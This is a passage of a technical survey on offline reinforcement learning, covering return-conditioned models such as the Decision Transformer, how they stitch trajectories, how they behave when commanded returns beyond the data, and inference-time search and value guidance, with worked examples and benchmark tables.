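An experiment with a simulated car on a line helps explain the collapse. A network learned the true values well when the recorded actions varied widely around the best one. When all the actions were close to the best one, their values were nearly the same, and the network extended that value to the whole range of actions, so it could not distinguish good actions from terrible ones. Runs of near-best actions can therefore produce an inaccurate value function, and QCS reduces that function's influence on those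 runs.

QCS averaged 90.3 on nine locomotion datasets, higher than either method it combines. IQL averaged 77.0, and Decision ConvFormer, the Decision Transformer variant QCS builds on, averaged 82.2. Kim and colleagues report that, on a range of locomotion datasets, QCS achieved higher returns than the best recorded trajectory, which can't be determined from a D4RL score alone. On HalfCheetah medium, QCS scored 59.0, while the Decision Transformer, Reinformer and Reinforced RCSL scored between 42 and 44. That dataset comes from a single controller, so the gain probably comes more from better individual actions than from joining different runs.

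The value weight needs care. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the score on Walker medium from 88.2 to 60.7.

The next table gives average AntMaze scores for the two medium and the two large datasets, rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Extra information | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | None | 1 | 0 |
| Elastic Decision Transformer | Returns at several history lengths | 0 | 0 |
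| Reinformer | Highest recorded returns | 12 | 0 |
| Reinforced RCSL, transformer version | Highest recorded returns | 2 | not reported |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | Pooled outcomes of single runs | 50 | 34 |
| QHyer | Pooled outcomes of single runs, and the goal | 93 | 51 |
| QCS, with returns | Value backup | 81 | 70 |
| IQL, without return conditioning | Value backup | 71–81 | 44–53 |

Predicting a high command is not enough in these mazes, and a value backup helps most in the large ones. The comparison is rough, though, because the papers for Reinformer and the 2025 method report the best score during training, while the QCS scores average the last ten evaluations. QHyer also receives the goal as an input, and in 2021 goal-conditioned models already did much better than return-conditioned ones on AntMaze.

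The network may also account for much of its high score on the medium maze. The QHyer paper reports scores of about 81 on the medium maze and 29 on the large one for Decision Mamba, which keeps the recorded returns but replaces the transformer's attention layers with a different sequence model. If those scores are reliable, the return labels are not the only reason the Decision Transformer does poorly on the medium maze.

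### Adding new runs to the data

Another group of methods keeps the learner unchanged and adds the missing combinations to its training set. One example is MBRCSL, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It trains a dynamics model to predict the next state and reward, and a policy to imitate the recorded behavior. It then runs the policy inside the dynamics model, keeps the simulated runs whose predicted returns exceed the best in the recorded data, and trains an ordinary return-conditioned model on those runs.

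In the S–M–N–T example, the clone earns 14 from S in one simulated run out of four, so the new data soon contain the best stitched path. But the method relies on the clone finding good combinations by chance, so if a path needed ten such choices with even odds, only about one simulated run in a thousand would contain it. Keeping only the runs with the highest predicted returns also favors those where the dynamics model's errors raised the prediction, and these errors have the same effect as lucky outcomes in the data.

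Ghugare and colleagues (2024) augment the training data without a dynamics model. Their method finds a training step whose run later passes close to a state in another run, and relabels that step with a goal the second run reached after that state. This adds the assumption that an agent can get from one nearby state to the other. A version for returns would relabel the step with the rewards collected on the way to the nearby state plus the second run's return-to-go from there, much like one relabeling pass of Reinforced RCSL with approximate matches.

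When a match is false, the model learns the wrong action. Lei and colleagues plotted the paths of a Decision Transformer trained this way in a medium maze. It reached goals that the plain transformer missed, but its paths often crossed walls. Two points on opposite sides of a wall are close in a straight line, but an agent has to travel a long way around the wall to get from one to the other.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRO*, replace straight-line distance with an estimate of the number of steps between two states. Their method builds a connection as follows:

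1. Choose a target state about the right number of steps from the end of a recorded segment.
2. Have a planner propose a sequence of actions to reach it.
3. Predict the result with a dynamics model, and use the distance from the target to correct the plan.
4. Add the predicted states and the actions to the dataset.

The distance estimate comes from a value backup, so ASTRO combines a backup with a dynamics model. Yu and colleagues report that the new data raised average scores on OGBench by 9.68 points, or 32.7 percent, across several offline reinforcement learning algorithms. An incorrect dynamics model would still produce connections that fail in the real environment. The new data can contain new actions as well as new combinations, so a policy trained on it could outperform the best stitched policy of the original log.

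*Needlework* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) applies explicit stitching to real robots that use camera images. Its method, NEEDLE, trains one network to propose short action sequences between two recorded observations. A verifier network predicts whether a sequence will reach its target and in how many steps. NEEDLE accepts a connection between two successful runs only if it shortens the remaining path. For example, if a run has 60 steps left and a 10-step connection leads to a point 25 steps from success in another run, the connection saves 25 steps. NEEDLE also connects failed runs to successful ones.

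A false approval would put a harmful action into the training data, so Ren and colleagues set the verifier's thresholds to keep such errors rare. They also stop the training example where the bridge ends, because the robot may arrive slightly off target and the recorded actions that follow might not work from there.

NEEDLE beat the strongest baseline by 24 percentage points at folding sweaters and 18 at racking dishes. With 50 trials per policy, the standard error of such a difference is up to 10 points if the trials are independent, so the dish result is less certain than a reader might assume from the headline average of 21. The baselines are other learned policies, so these results don't show that the robot beat its best recorded demonstration. NEEDLE is designed to find paths shorter than any recorded one, and its bridges can use actions that nobody recorded.

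### What remains of the commanded return

NEEDLE trains an imitation policy without returns, and ASTRO passes its data to standard offline reinforcement learning, so their results are evidence for stitching through data rather than for return conditioning. MBRCSL ends with ordinary return-conditioned training, but by then the dynamics model and the cloned policy have already generated the better runs.

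The Q-learning Decision Transformer still accepts a command, but a label of 14 at S is now an estimate of what the best continuation from S would earn, rather than what a run earned. The value learner therefore does the stitching, and the transformer turns the result into actions. QHyer uses the same kind of network but replaces returns with a learned value, so it is value-conditioned.

Reinformer and Reinforced RCSL stay closest to the original method because they train on recorded returns and need no backup in their single-step forms. Both predict the command instead of letting the user choose it, but the policy still links different returns to different actions, so a user could override the predicted command to request a lower return.

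Commanding a low return may not work with QCS, although it keeps the recorded returns as inputs. Its value term pushes the model toward high-value actions whatever return is commanded, so the command may have less control over the result. The benchmark scores cannot show this because they measure the return the model achieves, not how closely it follows a low command.

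## Asking for a return higher than any in the data

The best stitched policy often earns more than any recorded run, so a user who wants that policy may ask for a return that no run achieved. The theory of return conditioning does not predict the result, because the return coverage is zero at that return. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, show that the supervised part of the training loss also does not constrain the model's output above the highest recorded return, because there are no examples there.

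When the requested return is higher than any in the data, a trained network's action depends on how the network combines the return with its other inputs, how actions varied with returns in the data, and how the designer scales the return.

The way a model's target return is scaled affects how far an unreachable target takes the input from the training data. The Decision Transformer receives the total reward still to come, while RvS receives that total divided by the number of steps left. Suppose a user commands 500 points more than the model can earn in a run of 1,000 steps. The Decision Transformer's input stays 500 points too high for the whole run. For RvS, the excess is 0.5 points per step at the start, 5 with 100 steps left and 50 with 10 steps left, so the input moves further from the training data as the run goes on.

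### Four possible results

In a simple example, a cart makes one run at a fixed throttle between 0 and 1. Its return is 10 times the throttle for settings up to 0.8, but above that it tips over and earns nothing. The training data contains runs at throttles spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.5, so the recorded returns range from 1 to 5.

| Result | Command | Throttle | Return | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
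| Plateau at the best seen | 7 | 0.5 | 5 | The network's response levels off at the top of the data |
| Default behavior | 7 | 0.3 | 3 | The network makes little use of the return |
| Real gain | 7 | 0.7 | 7 | The network continues the trend, and the trend holds |
| Collapse | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | The network continues the trend past the point where it holds |

The same network produces both the gain and the collapse because it has learned that the throttle is a tenth of the return, which is true only up to 8 points. That limit can't be inferred from the log, which would be the same if the cart tipped over at a throttle of 0.55.

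In longer tasks, a command can also start outside the data and enter it later, as the command of 14 did in the S–M–N–T example when the network happened to move to M. Collapse can also build up over several steps, because one bad action may put a walking robot in a posture that no run contains.

### The Seaquest result

In 2021, Chen and colleagues varied the return they asked the Decision Transformer for over a wide range, on four Atari games and on the medium-replay locomotion datasets. The returns it achieved correlated strongly with the returns requested on every task, and the two matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, they also requested returns higher than any in the training data. They concluded that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

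For Seaquest, the Decision Transformer was given a target return of 1,450, which the paper describes as about five times the highest return in the dataset, so that maximum was about 290. The model scored 1,129, nearly four times the maximum, but a clone with the same network and no return input scored 969. The 160-point difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, and each method had only three runs.

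Qbert shows the same pattern. The command of 2,500 was again about five times the maximum return in the data, which puts that maximum near 500. The Decision Transformer scored 2,216 and the clone 2,464.

The final scores and the recorded returns probably use different units, since it would be surprising for plain cloning to earn three to five times the best return in its data. Atari agents often train on rewards capped at 1 point each, while final scores count full game points. Seaquest and Qbert award many points at a time, so capping would shrink their recorded returns. In Pong, which awards one point at a time, the Decision Transformer scored 17.1, below the 20 it was asked for, which was about the recorded maximum.

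The Seaquest score shows only a small lead over a behavior-cloned model. It would also beat the best recorded trajectory if taken at face value, but its units are in doubt. It is far below the true optimum, since a professional player scores 42,055.

Asking for a high return sometimes hurt performance. Chen and colleagues asked for expert-level returns in Hopper and Walker but only half of expert performance in HalfCheetah. They found that the lower target worked better there because the HalfCheetah data contained lower returns relative to an expert's.

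### Which models collapse

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared how RvS and the Decision Transformer perform when asked for returns higher than any in the training data. The Decision Transformer's performance remained stable on all three Walker datasets. RvS remained stable on the medium and medium-expert datasets, but on medium-replay its returns dropped quickly once the requested return passed a certain point near the highest return in the dataset.

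They attribute part of the difference to the data. Most medium-replay runs have low returns, so the network is trained on few examples of how actions change near the top of the range. They attribute the rest to the architecture. A transformer receives the state and the return as separate tokens, and its attention layers can give an unfamiliar return little weight. RvS feeds both into one feedforward network, which cannot ignore the return.

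To test this, Nguyen and colleagues joined the state and the return into a single token in an otherwise ordinary Decision Transformer. Its performance depended strongly on the requested return and fell quickly when that return was outside the range in the data. This supports their explanation and shows that the averaging in RvS cannot be the only cause, since the modified transformer still received total returns, not averages.

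A model that gives little weight to an unfamiliar command continues with familiar behavior rather than extrapolating. This prevents it from failing when the requested return is too high, but it may also stop the model from following commands that the data do cover.

### Training a plateau

Nguyen and colleagues propose two changes to training, which together they call ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning (CWBC). The first draws good trajectories more often. It sorts the runs into 20 groups by return and samples group $b$ with probability

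$$P(b) \propto \frac{f_b}{f_b+\lambda}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\hat r^\star-\bar r_b}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $f_b$ is the group's share of the runs, $\bar r_b$ is its average return and $\hat r^\star$ is the highest recorded return. For locomotion, $\lambda$ is 0.01 and $\kappa$ is the gap between the highest return and the 90th percentile.

Suppose 90 percent of the runs have returns $3\kappa$ below the best, and another 1 percent have the best return. Uniform sampling draws from the large group 90 times as often as from the small one. The formula gives the large group a weight of 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 and the small group a weight of 0.5, so training draws from the small group ten times as often as from the large one. The poor runs remain in the data, whereas top-percent cloning discards them.

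The second change creates training examples with return labels higher than any in the data. It takes the runs in the top 5 percent and adds a random amount to their return labels, raising each to at least $\hat r^\star$. A penalty then pushes the model to output the recorded action despite the higher label. In the cart example, this would train the network to output a throttle of about 0.5 when given a command of 7. In the locomotion tasks, the raised labels extend about 3,460 points above the recorded maximum, so a command beyond that is again outside the training data.

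The table shows some of the 2022 D4RL scores when the command was an expert's return on every dataset:

| Dataset | RvS | RvS with CWBC | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with CWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Walker medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
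| Average of nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

On HalfCheetah medium-replay, RvS did slightly worse than random actions when asked for an expert's return. The two HalfCheetah datasets in the table account for more than 60 percent of RvS's total improvement from CWBC. On the medium data, RvS with CWBC scored 42.2, about the same as the Decision Transformer and slightly below the 43.1 that Chen and colleagues reported for plain cloning. CWBC therefore brought RvS back to a plateau at the level of ordinary imitation.

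The penalty produced most of this effect. On HalfCheetah medium, reweighting alone lowered the RvS score to 4.0, while the penalty alone raised it to 40.7. But the penalty has to apply only to good runs. When Nguyen and colleagues extended it to half or all of the runs, performance on Walker medium-replay was poor, because the model learned to copy mediocre behavior when asked for high returns.

### Whether to clip the command

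A simpler remedy is to cap the commanded return at the highest return in the data. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the three Walker datasets with commands of 0.8 and 1 times the highest recorded return, and 1 and 2 times an expert's return. The best command for RvS depended on the dataset. It was 0.8 times the recorded maximum on medium, and the maximum on medium-replay and medium-expert. With CWBC, commanding the expert's return matched or exceeded RvS's best result on all three.

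They also object, correctly in principle, that clipping stops the model from extrapolating. With the command clipped to 5, the cart can never reach 7. In the S–M–N–T problem, clipping at S would rule out the command of 14, which gave the network at least a chance of moving to M.

But the penalty in CWBC also discourages extrapolation, since it trains the model to repeat recorded actions when the requested return is high. Nguyen and colleagues reply that training balances the penalty against the original loss, which leaves some room to extrapolate. They cite results on Qbert and Seaquest, where they report that CWBC earned much more than the best recorded return. They use the same maxima as Chen and colleagues, so the doubt about units applies here too. On a scale where 100 is a professional player's score, CWBC scored 19.1 on Qbert and 1.4 on Seaquest, while plain cloning scored 17.3 and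 2.1.

### Checking candidate actions against the command

Later methods use a learned value function to make achieved returns follow commands. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, add a verification step to a transformer. At each step, their method, Doctor, works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ commands at random from a narrow range around the requested return $g$.
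2. Generate one candidate action from each command.
3. Estimate each candidate's value with a second output of the same transformer.
4. Carry out the candidate whose estimated value is closest to $g$.

If the candidate actions have values of 4, 6 and 9, a command of 7 selects the action worth 6. Any command above 9, such as 20, selects the action worth 9, which is the best available.

Pei and colleagues prove that the gap between $g$ and the true value of the chosen action is at most

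$$\rho_N + 2\epsilon,$$

where $\rho_N$ is the gap for the closest candidate and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated values. More candidates tend to reduce $\rho_N$, but they cannot reduce $\epsilon$, and every extra candidate is another chance for a serious overestimate.

Doctor did best in a test that asked for returns near and above the highest in the training data. Pei and colleagues removed the highest-return runs from the Hopper and Walker medium-replay datasets, then commanded a wide range of returns, including some above the remaining maximum. Doctor's achieved returns stayed closer to the commands than the Decision Transformer's did. In a separate test on the medium datasets, removing Doctor's verification step raised the average error from 16.2 to 26.2 points on HalfCheetah and from 12.0 to 28.6 on Walker.

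The method can choose only among actions that its generator proposes. Its value estimates are also limited, because the backup uses the next action in the recorded run instead of the best one. In the S–M–N–T log, the move from S to M would keep a value of 4 because the bad action followed it. Given a command of 14, the method would then choose the move to N, which has a value of 6.

### When a high command means "maximize the learned value"

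Yang and Zhang's method, Q-ALIGN DT, changes the training instead. It trains a value function $Q$ alongside the transformer and repeatedly shifts the command by a random amount. If the value of the model's action moves in the opposite direction from the command, the method penalizes the model in proportion to the difference in value. This teaches the model to choose more valuable actions when given higher commands.

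This rule greatly reduces the number of possible policies. With 10 actions and 10 command levels in one state, there are $10^{10}$ ways to assign actions to commands, but only 92,378 in which the action's value never falls as the command rises. Yang and Zhang use Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound for a finite log to argue that a smaller set of policies needs less data. But the full bound divides by the return coverage, so it gives no guarantee for a command higher than any return in the data.

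A different theorem covers that case. As the command grows without limit, the model's action becomes

$$\arg\max_a Q(s,a),$$

the action with the highest learned value. The proof follows from the gap in the supervised loss. Above the highest recorded return, that part of the loss disappears and only the ordering penalty remains. The penalty is zero only if the action is worth at least as much as every action the model would choose at a lower command. Asking for an impossible return is then equivalent to ordinary value maximization.

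The theorem assumes that the data contain every action in every state, which no dataset of continuous movements does. It also describes a limit that training does not reach, because the random shifts have a finite size and very high commands rarely or never occur. The model also inherits any errors in $Q$, so an action whose value $Q$ overestimates looks like the best response to a high command.

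The value function has to improve during training, or the model would only learn to rank the recorded behavior. Yang and Zhang therefore compute each backup using the action that the model chooses under a raised command. They prove that if the increase is large enough, the policy converges to the best one that can be stitched together from recorded actions. In the S–M–N–T example, this would give the move to M a value of 14, and the model would choose it under a high command. In practice, a larger increase can make training unstable, so they tune its size.

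Q-ALIGN DT averaged 95.2 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 90.3 for QCS and 76.2 for the Decision Transformer. Yang and Zhang also commanded returns across the D4RL scale and computed the root-mean-square difference between commanded and achieved scores. The average error was 9.0 for Q-ALIGN DT, 21.4 for the Decision Transformer and 32.8 for QCS. The large error for QCS supports the suspicion that its value term weakens the effect of the commanded return.

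These errors combine two failures, because a model can miss a commanded return when its return doesn't depend on the command or when it can't earn a return that high. For HalfCheetah medium, the two can be separated by calculating the error each would produce, given a model's reported score. If the commands are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always earns that score has a larger error than one that matches every command up to that score and then levels off.

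| Model | Score | Error if it ignores commands | Error if it follows, then levels off | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 42.6 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
| QCS | 59.0 | 30.2 | 15.2 | 28.9 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 65.3 | 32.7 | 11.8 | 12.4 |

On this dataset, the Decision Transformer and QCS behave almost as if they had no return input. Q-ALIGN DT follows commands closely up to about 65 and then levels off. Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the Decision Transformer matched commanded returns almost perfectly on HalfCheetah, but they used medium-replay data. On that data, the same arithmetic gives an error of 31.8 if the model ignores commands and 29.1 if it follows them. The measured error of 30.9 is too close to both to show which it does.

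Even Q-ALIGN DT plateaued when commanded to reach returns near 100. Its plateau was higher than the other models' because the value function had raised it during training.

### Better actions that nobody recorded

The one-state problem of Lin and colleagues, with a reward of $1-a^2$ and no recorded actions between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, tests whether a model can choose actions absent from its data. Recorded actions get closer to the optimum, 0, as the return rises. On the positive side, the action that earns a return of $g$ is $\sqrt{1-g}$, which falls to 0.5 as the return approaches 0.75. A model that extended this curve in a straight line from there would output an action of 0.25 for a target return of 1 and earn 0.94. In the 2025 test, the Decision Transformer did not use this trend, and only methods guided by a learned value function reached the better actions.

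This is one small problem, and another network or scaling might have followed the curve. But if a plain return-conditioned model misses new actions here, there is little reason to expect it to find them in a complex task.

### Checking before a trial

Asking for a return higher than any in the data can help when the early steps happen to lead to states where the return still to be earned is within the range of the data, when the relationship between actions and returns continues smoothly beyond the best recorded run, or when a reliable value function guides the model's response. An operator can look for some of these conditions using only the logged data.

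One check is to give the trained model recorded states and raise the requested return step by step past the recorded maximum. If the actions stop changing, the model has reached a plateau. If they match those of a plain behavior-cloning model at every requested return, the return input has little effect. Actions that move steadily towards the motors' limits are a warning of collapse. For a model like RvS, the check should include states from late in the run, where the excess return requested per step is largest.

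A second check adapts Pei and colleagues' design. The operator withholds the best runs, trains on the rest, and commands the withheld returns in the states where those runs began. Pei and colleagues measured the achieved returns in a simulator, but an operator without one can still compare the model's actions with those in the withheld runs. Agreement suggests the trend continued over that part of the range. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because a different action might be equally good.

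Neither check can confirm that actions missing from the data would raise the return. To find out, the operator has to request a return slightly above the recorded maximum and raise it in small steps, in a setting where a failed run does little harm.

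## Search and value guidance at inference time

A return-conditioned model turns a command directly into an action. Designers can instead have the sequence model propose actions and predict their results, then use a separate procedure to compare the predicted futures and choose one. This allows stitching without changing the training labels, because the procedure can follow a step learned from one run with a step learned from another.

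Suppose a model has learned every recorded transition and reward in the S–M–N–T example. From S, it predicts a reward of 4 for moving to M and 1 for moving to N. At M, it predicts 0 for the bad action and 10 for the good one, and at N it predicts 5 for the recorded action. A search that adds the rewards along each two-step path gets totals of 4, 14 and 6, and chooses the path with 14. The user does not have to specify that return or even know that it is possible.

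### The Trajectory Transformer

Janner, Li and Levine built a planner of this kind in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021), at about the same time as the Decision Transformer. Their Trajectory Transformer learns to predict states, rewards and returns-to-go as well as actions.

The network works with tokens, so Janner and colleagues convert continuous numbers to discrete ones by dividing the range of each state and action dimension into 100 intervals and replacing each number with its interval's label. In the *uniform* version the intervals are equally wide, and in the *quantile* version they contain equal shares of the data. A step with $N$ state dimensions and $M$ action dimensions becomes $N+M+2$ tokens, the last two for the reward and the return-to-go.

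To choose an action, the planner uses beam search, a method that language-model designers use to find probable sentences:

1. Start from the current state and a few recent steps.
2. Sample possible actions from the model's more probable action tokens, and predict the next state, reward and return-to-go for each.
3. Score each partial plan by its predicted rewards so far plus the predicted return-to-go, and keep the 256 best.
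4. Extend those plans in the same way until they are 15 steps long.
5. Carry out the first action of the best plan, observe the result and start again.

The *beam width*, the number of plans the search keeps, can determine whether the search stitches. In the S–M–N–T log, a return of 0 followed the move from S to M, so the move scores 4 + 0 = 4 after one step. The move to N scores 1 + 5 = 6. A beam of width one drops M and finishes with 6. A beam of width two keeps both moves, finds the good action at the next step and finishes with 14. To stitch, the search has to keep a plan that looks worse until it passes the point where the runs cross.

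This assumes that the model's predictions at M depend only on M. The Trajectory Transformer also sees recent steps, so, like the Decision Transformer, it may never propose the good action in a plan that came from S. Janner and colleagues found two patterns in how it used earlier tokens. In one, it predicted the next state almost entirely from the preceding step, which suits stitching. In the other, its action predictions relied more on earlier actions than on earlier states, which could make a plan keep following the run it started from.

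On nine D4RL locomotion datasets in 2021, the quantile version averaged 78.9, about one point above CQL and four above the Decision Transformer. The uniform version averaged 72.6. Almost all of the gap between the two versions came from HalfCheetah medium-expert, where the uniform version's intervals were too coarse for the expert's precise movements. On the other eight datasets, their averages were less than half a point apart.

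Sparse rewards are harder for this planner. If the goal of a maze lies beyond the last planned step, every plan has a predicted reward of zero, and only the return-to-go can separate good plans from bad ones. Janner and colleagues report that this estimate becomes too uninformative in such tasks, since it describes what the behavior policy went on to earn. For AntMaze, they replaced it with the Q-function of the value-based method IQL:

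| AntMaze dataset | Decision Transformer | IQL alone | Trajectory Transformer with IQL's Q-function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 59.2 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Medium, play | 0.0 | 71.2 | 93.3 |
| Medium, diverse | 0.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| Large, play | 0.0 | 39.6 | 66.7 |
| Large, diverse | 0.0 | 47.5 | 60.0 |
| Average | 11.8 | 63.2 | 84.0 |

Janner and colleagues give no AntMaze score for the planner without the Q-function, so the table shows the gain from adding search to a value function but not the reverse. Each planner score comes from only 15 attempts, so a score of 66.7 means ten successes. The 12.5-point lead over IQL on the last dataset is about one standard error and could be chance, but the average lead of about 21 points is too large to be chance.

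The Q-function does part of the stitching here, because IQL computes it with a backup. In the S–M–N–T example, a correct Q-function gives the move to M a value of 14, so even a beam of width one would keep that move.

### Sampling a high return

A much cheaper procedure leaves the model's action predictions alone and chooses only the command. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one transformer on 41 Atari games, using data from every stage of earlier agents' training. At each moment of play, the model predicts a probability $P_\theta(R)$ for each possible return-to-go $R$. The procedure then draws the command from

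$$P(R) \propto P_\theta(R)\,\exp\left(\kappa\,\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}\right),$$

where $R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest returns and $\kappa = 10$. The idea comes from language modeling, where a classifier can steer a model towards text with a desired property.

With three possible returns, the calculation looks like this:

| Return | Model's probability | Exponential weight | Probability of commanding it |
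|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 9% | 148 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 1% | 22,026 | 93.9% |

The rule usually selects the rare high return as the command, but only if the model gives it a reasonable probability. If the model's probability for 100 were one in a million, the rule would select 50 about 93 percent of the time and 100 less than once in 500 draws. The rule also magnifies the model's mistakes. If a network wrongly gives a 1 percent probability to an unattainable return, the rule will select that return most of the time.

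The procedure draws a new command at every step, so it resembles the methods that predict the highest recorded return. Like them, it would send the model from S to N.

In 2022, Lee and colleagues' model with 200 million parameters scored 126 percent of human performance, compared with 101 percent for the training data, both averaged over the middle half of the games. The model beat a clone with the same architecture in 31 of the 41 games. Lee and colleagues also ran a control that many studies lack, comparing a return-conditioned model trained on all the data with a clone trained on the top 10 percent of trajectories. With 40 million parameters, the return-conditioned model did better, so filtering alone does not explain the gain. They trained each model only once because of the cost.

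They also compared the model's three best runs in each game with the best recorded score, and found significant improvements in a number of games. This comparison shows that the model can beat the best recorded score, but not that it does so on average. They did not report the same comparison for the clone, so it is unclear how much the return sampling contributed.

### Choosing and adjusting actions with a critic

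If a critic is available, the designer can leave out the commanded return and predicted futures. In *reranking*, the policy proposes several actions, the critic estimates the value of each, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. The verification step of Pei and colleagues works similarly, but it picks the action whose estimated value is closest to the commanded return.

A policy cloned from the S–M–N–T log proposes M half the time, so a sample of five proposals includes M 97 percent of the time. If the critic correctly values M at 14 and the alternative at 6, it selects M. At M, the same procedure finds the good action, so reranking can reach the best stitched policy. The stitching happens in the critic's value backup, and the policy restricts the choice to actions recorded in the log.

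Reranking $N$ proposals can make an action at most $N$ times as likely as it was under the original policy, because the critic can only choose from actions the policy proposes. An action that the policy takes once in a thousand visits needs hundreds of proposals to have a good chance of appearing among them. The untried action at M is worth 20, but an ideal clone never proposes it, so reranking cannot select it.

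Lin and colleagues remove this restriction in Action Gradient, the method that found unrecorded actions in their one-state problem. It starts with the action $a^0$ from a Decision Transformer and repeatedly applies

$$a^{i+1} = a^i + \eta\,\nabla_{a}\, Q(s, a^i),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each change. The agent then carries out whichever of these actions has the highest estimated value. Unlike the methods that put a value term in the training loss, this one changes nothing in the transformer, and a designer can adjust or switch off the correction afterwards.

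In 2025, Lin and colleagues added value guidance from a critic to a version of Reinformer, which improved the score in every D4RL environment they tested except the largest Maze2D maze. They trained the critic with IQL on recorded actions only, so that errors in its estimates for the adjusted actions could not compound through its backups.

This precaution does not make the critic accurate for actions outside the data. If the critic learned only from near-best actions, as in Kim and colleagues' simulated-car experiment, its gradient contains little information about how to adjust an action. Adjustments can therefore hurt most when the data come from an expert and the original action needed no correction.

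### Guidance that sharpens a conditional policy

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, strengthen the effect of a condition instead of searching over actions. They use a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts with random noise and changes it in small steps until it becomes an action. (Their experiments use a closely related design called flow matching.)

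One network learns to produce actions both with and without a label $o$ that marks an action as good. During training, the designer deletes the label from about a tenth of the examples. At each step of generating an action, the procedure combines the network's two outputs:

$$v = (1-w)\,v_{\text{without label}} + w\,v_{\text{with label}}.$$

A *guidance weight* $w$ of 0 gives plain behavior cloning, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. A larger weight continues in the same direction, past the conditioned output. In the ideal case, the resulting policy is

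$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\,p(o \mid s,a)^w.$$

At $w=1$, this is the Bayes formula for conditioning. A larger exponent gives more influence to how well an action works and less to how common it was. The table shows the effect in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' second example, where the better action succeeds 90 percent of the time but makes up only 10 percent of the data:

| Guidance weight | Probability of the better action | Average return |
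|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 0.89 |

No commanded return solved this problem, but a weight of 3 nearly reaches the best possible average of 0.9.

Frans and colleagues prove that guidance never lowers the average return below that of the behavior policy, under one main condition. The label's probability must not fall as an action's *advantage* rises. The advantage is how much more the action earns than the average action in that state, assuming that the behavior policy makes all the later choices. Writing $f$ for the weight that an action receives and $Q$ for its value, the key step is

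$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[Q f] \ge \mathbb{E}_\beta[Q]\;\mathbb{E}_\beta[f].$$

If $f$ never decreases as $Q$ increases, reweighting by $f$ moves probability towards higher-value actions, so the average value cannot fall. A standard theorem extends this result from single states to whole runs. Raising $f$ to any power $w \ge 0$ keeps it non-decreasing, so the result holds for all such weights.

The condition excludes some lucky returns. Suppose the choice is between a safe action that always returns 0.9 and a gamble that sometimes returns 1. The label "returned 1" has zero probability after the safe action, even though that action has the higher advantage. Raising zero to a higher power still gives zero, so no guidance weight can recover the safe action.

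The values in the theorem also assume that the behavior policy makes the later choices, which limits stitching. A clone of the S–M–N–T log takes the good action at M half the time, so the move to M is worth 4 + 5 = 9 and the move to N is worth 6. Strong guidance with correct values would choose M, then the good action, and earn 14. If the clone took the good action only one time in ten, the move to M would be worth 4 + 1 = 5, and stronger guidance would favor N. Frans and colleagues describe their method as one step of policy improvement, whereas full value-based learning takes many.

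Their 2025 experiments first applied guidance to goal-conditioned cloning, without a value function. Compared with the same kind of policy at a weight of 1, a fixed weight of 3 raised the average success rate from 19 to 24 percent over 17 OGBench tasks and from 10 to 17 percent on seven tasks with camera images. On individual tasks, success rose from 4 to 30 percent in the giant point maze but fell from 46 to 41 percent in the point maze with random teleports, and the four-legged robot still reached only 1 percent of goals in its giant maze. These mazes used OGBench's navigation data rather than its stitching data, so the gains are not evidence that guidance can join short runs.

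Frans and colleagues also used IQL's value function to label each action by whether its advantage was at least zero. On eight Robomimic datasets, the guided policy matched or beat both of the other diffusion-based methods they tested. Varying the weight changed performance in these tests, which the theorem does not explain, because with a yes-or-no criterion $f$ is always 0 or 1 and raising it to a power changes nothing. The effect must come from how the trained network departs from the ideal formula. The theorem assumes exact advantages and exact sampling from the reweighted policy, and neither holds in practice.

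Higher weights usually improved performance, but on some tasks performance declined beyond a certain weight. Frans and colleagues attribute this to actions that lie too far from the data. A designer can try several weights on a single trained network, which takes much less computation than retraining. But in the experiments with a value function, they chose the weight separately for each task, and a learner with no access to the environment could not choose it by trial and error.

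Guidance can also use predicted results. *ReGuide* (2026) steers a robot's diffusion policy with a dynamics model trained on both successful and failed runs of that policy.

### How search exploits model errors

All these procedures favor the options with the highest predictions, and a prediction can be high because it is wrong. Suppose a familiar plan earns 5 points and the model predicts this correctly. Unfamiliar plans earn nothing, but the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Each unfamiliar plan then has about a 5 percent chance of being predicted to earn more than the familiar one. The chance that at least one is rises to 39 percent with ten such plans and over 99 percent with a hundred. A search over a hundred unfamiliar plans would therefore almost always choose one that earns nothing, despite its higher predicted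 return.

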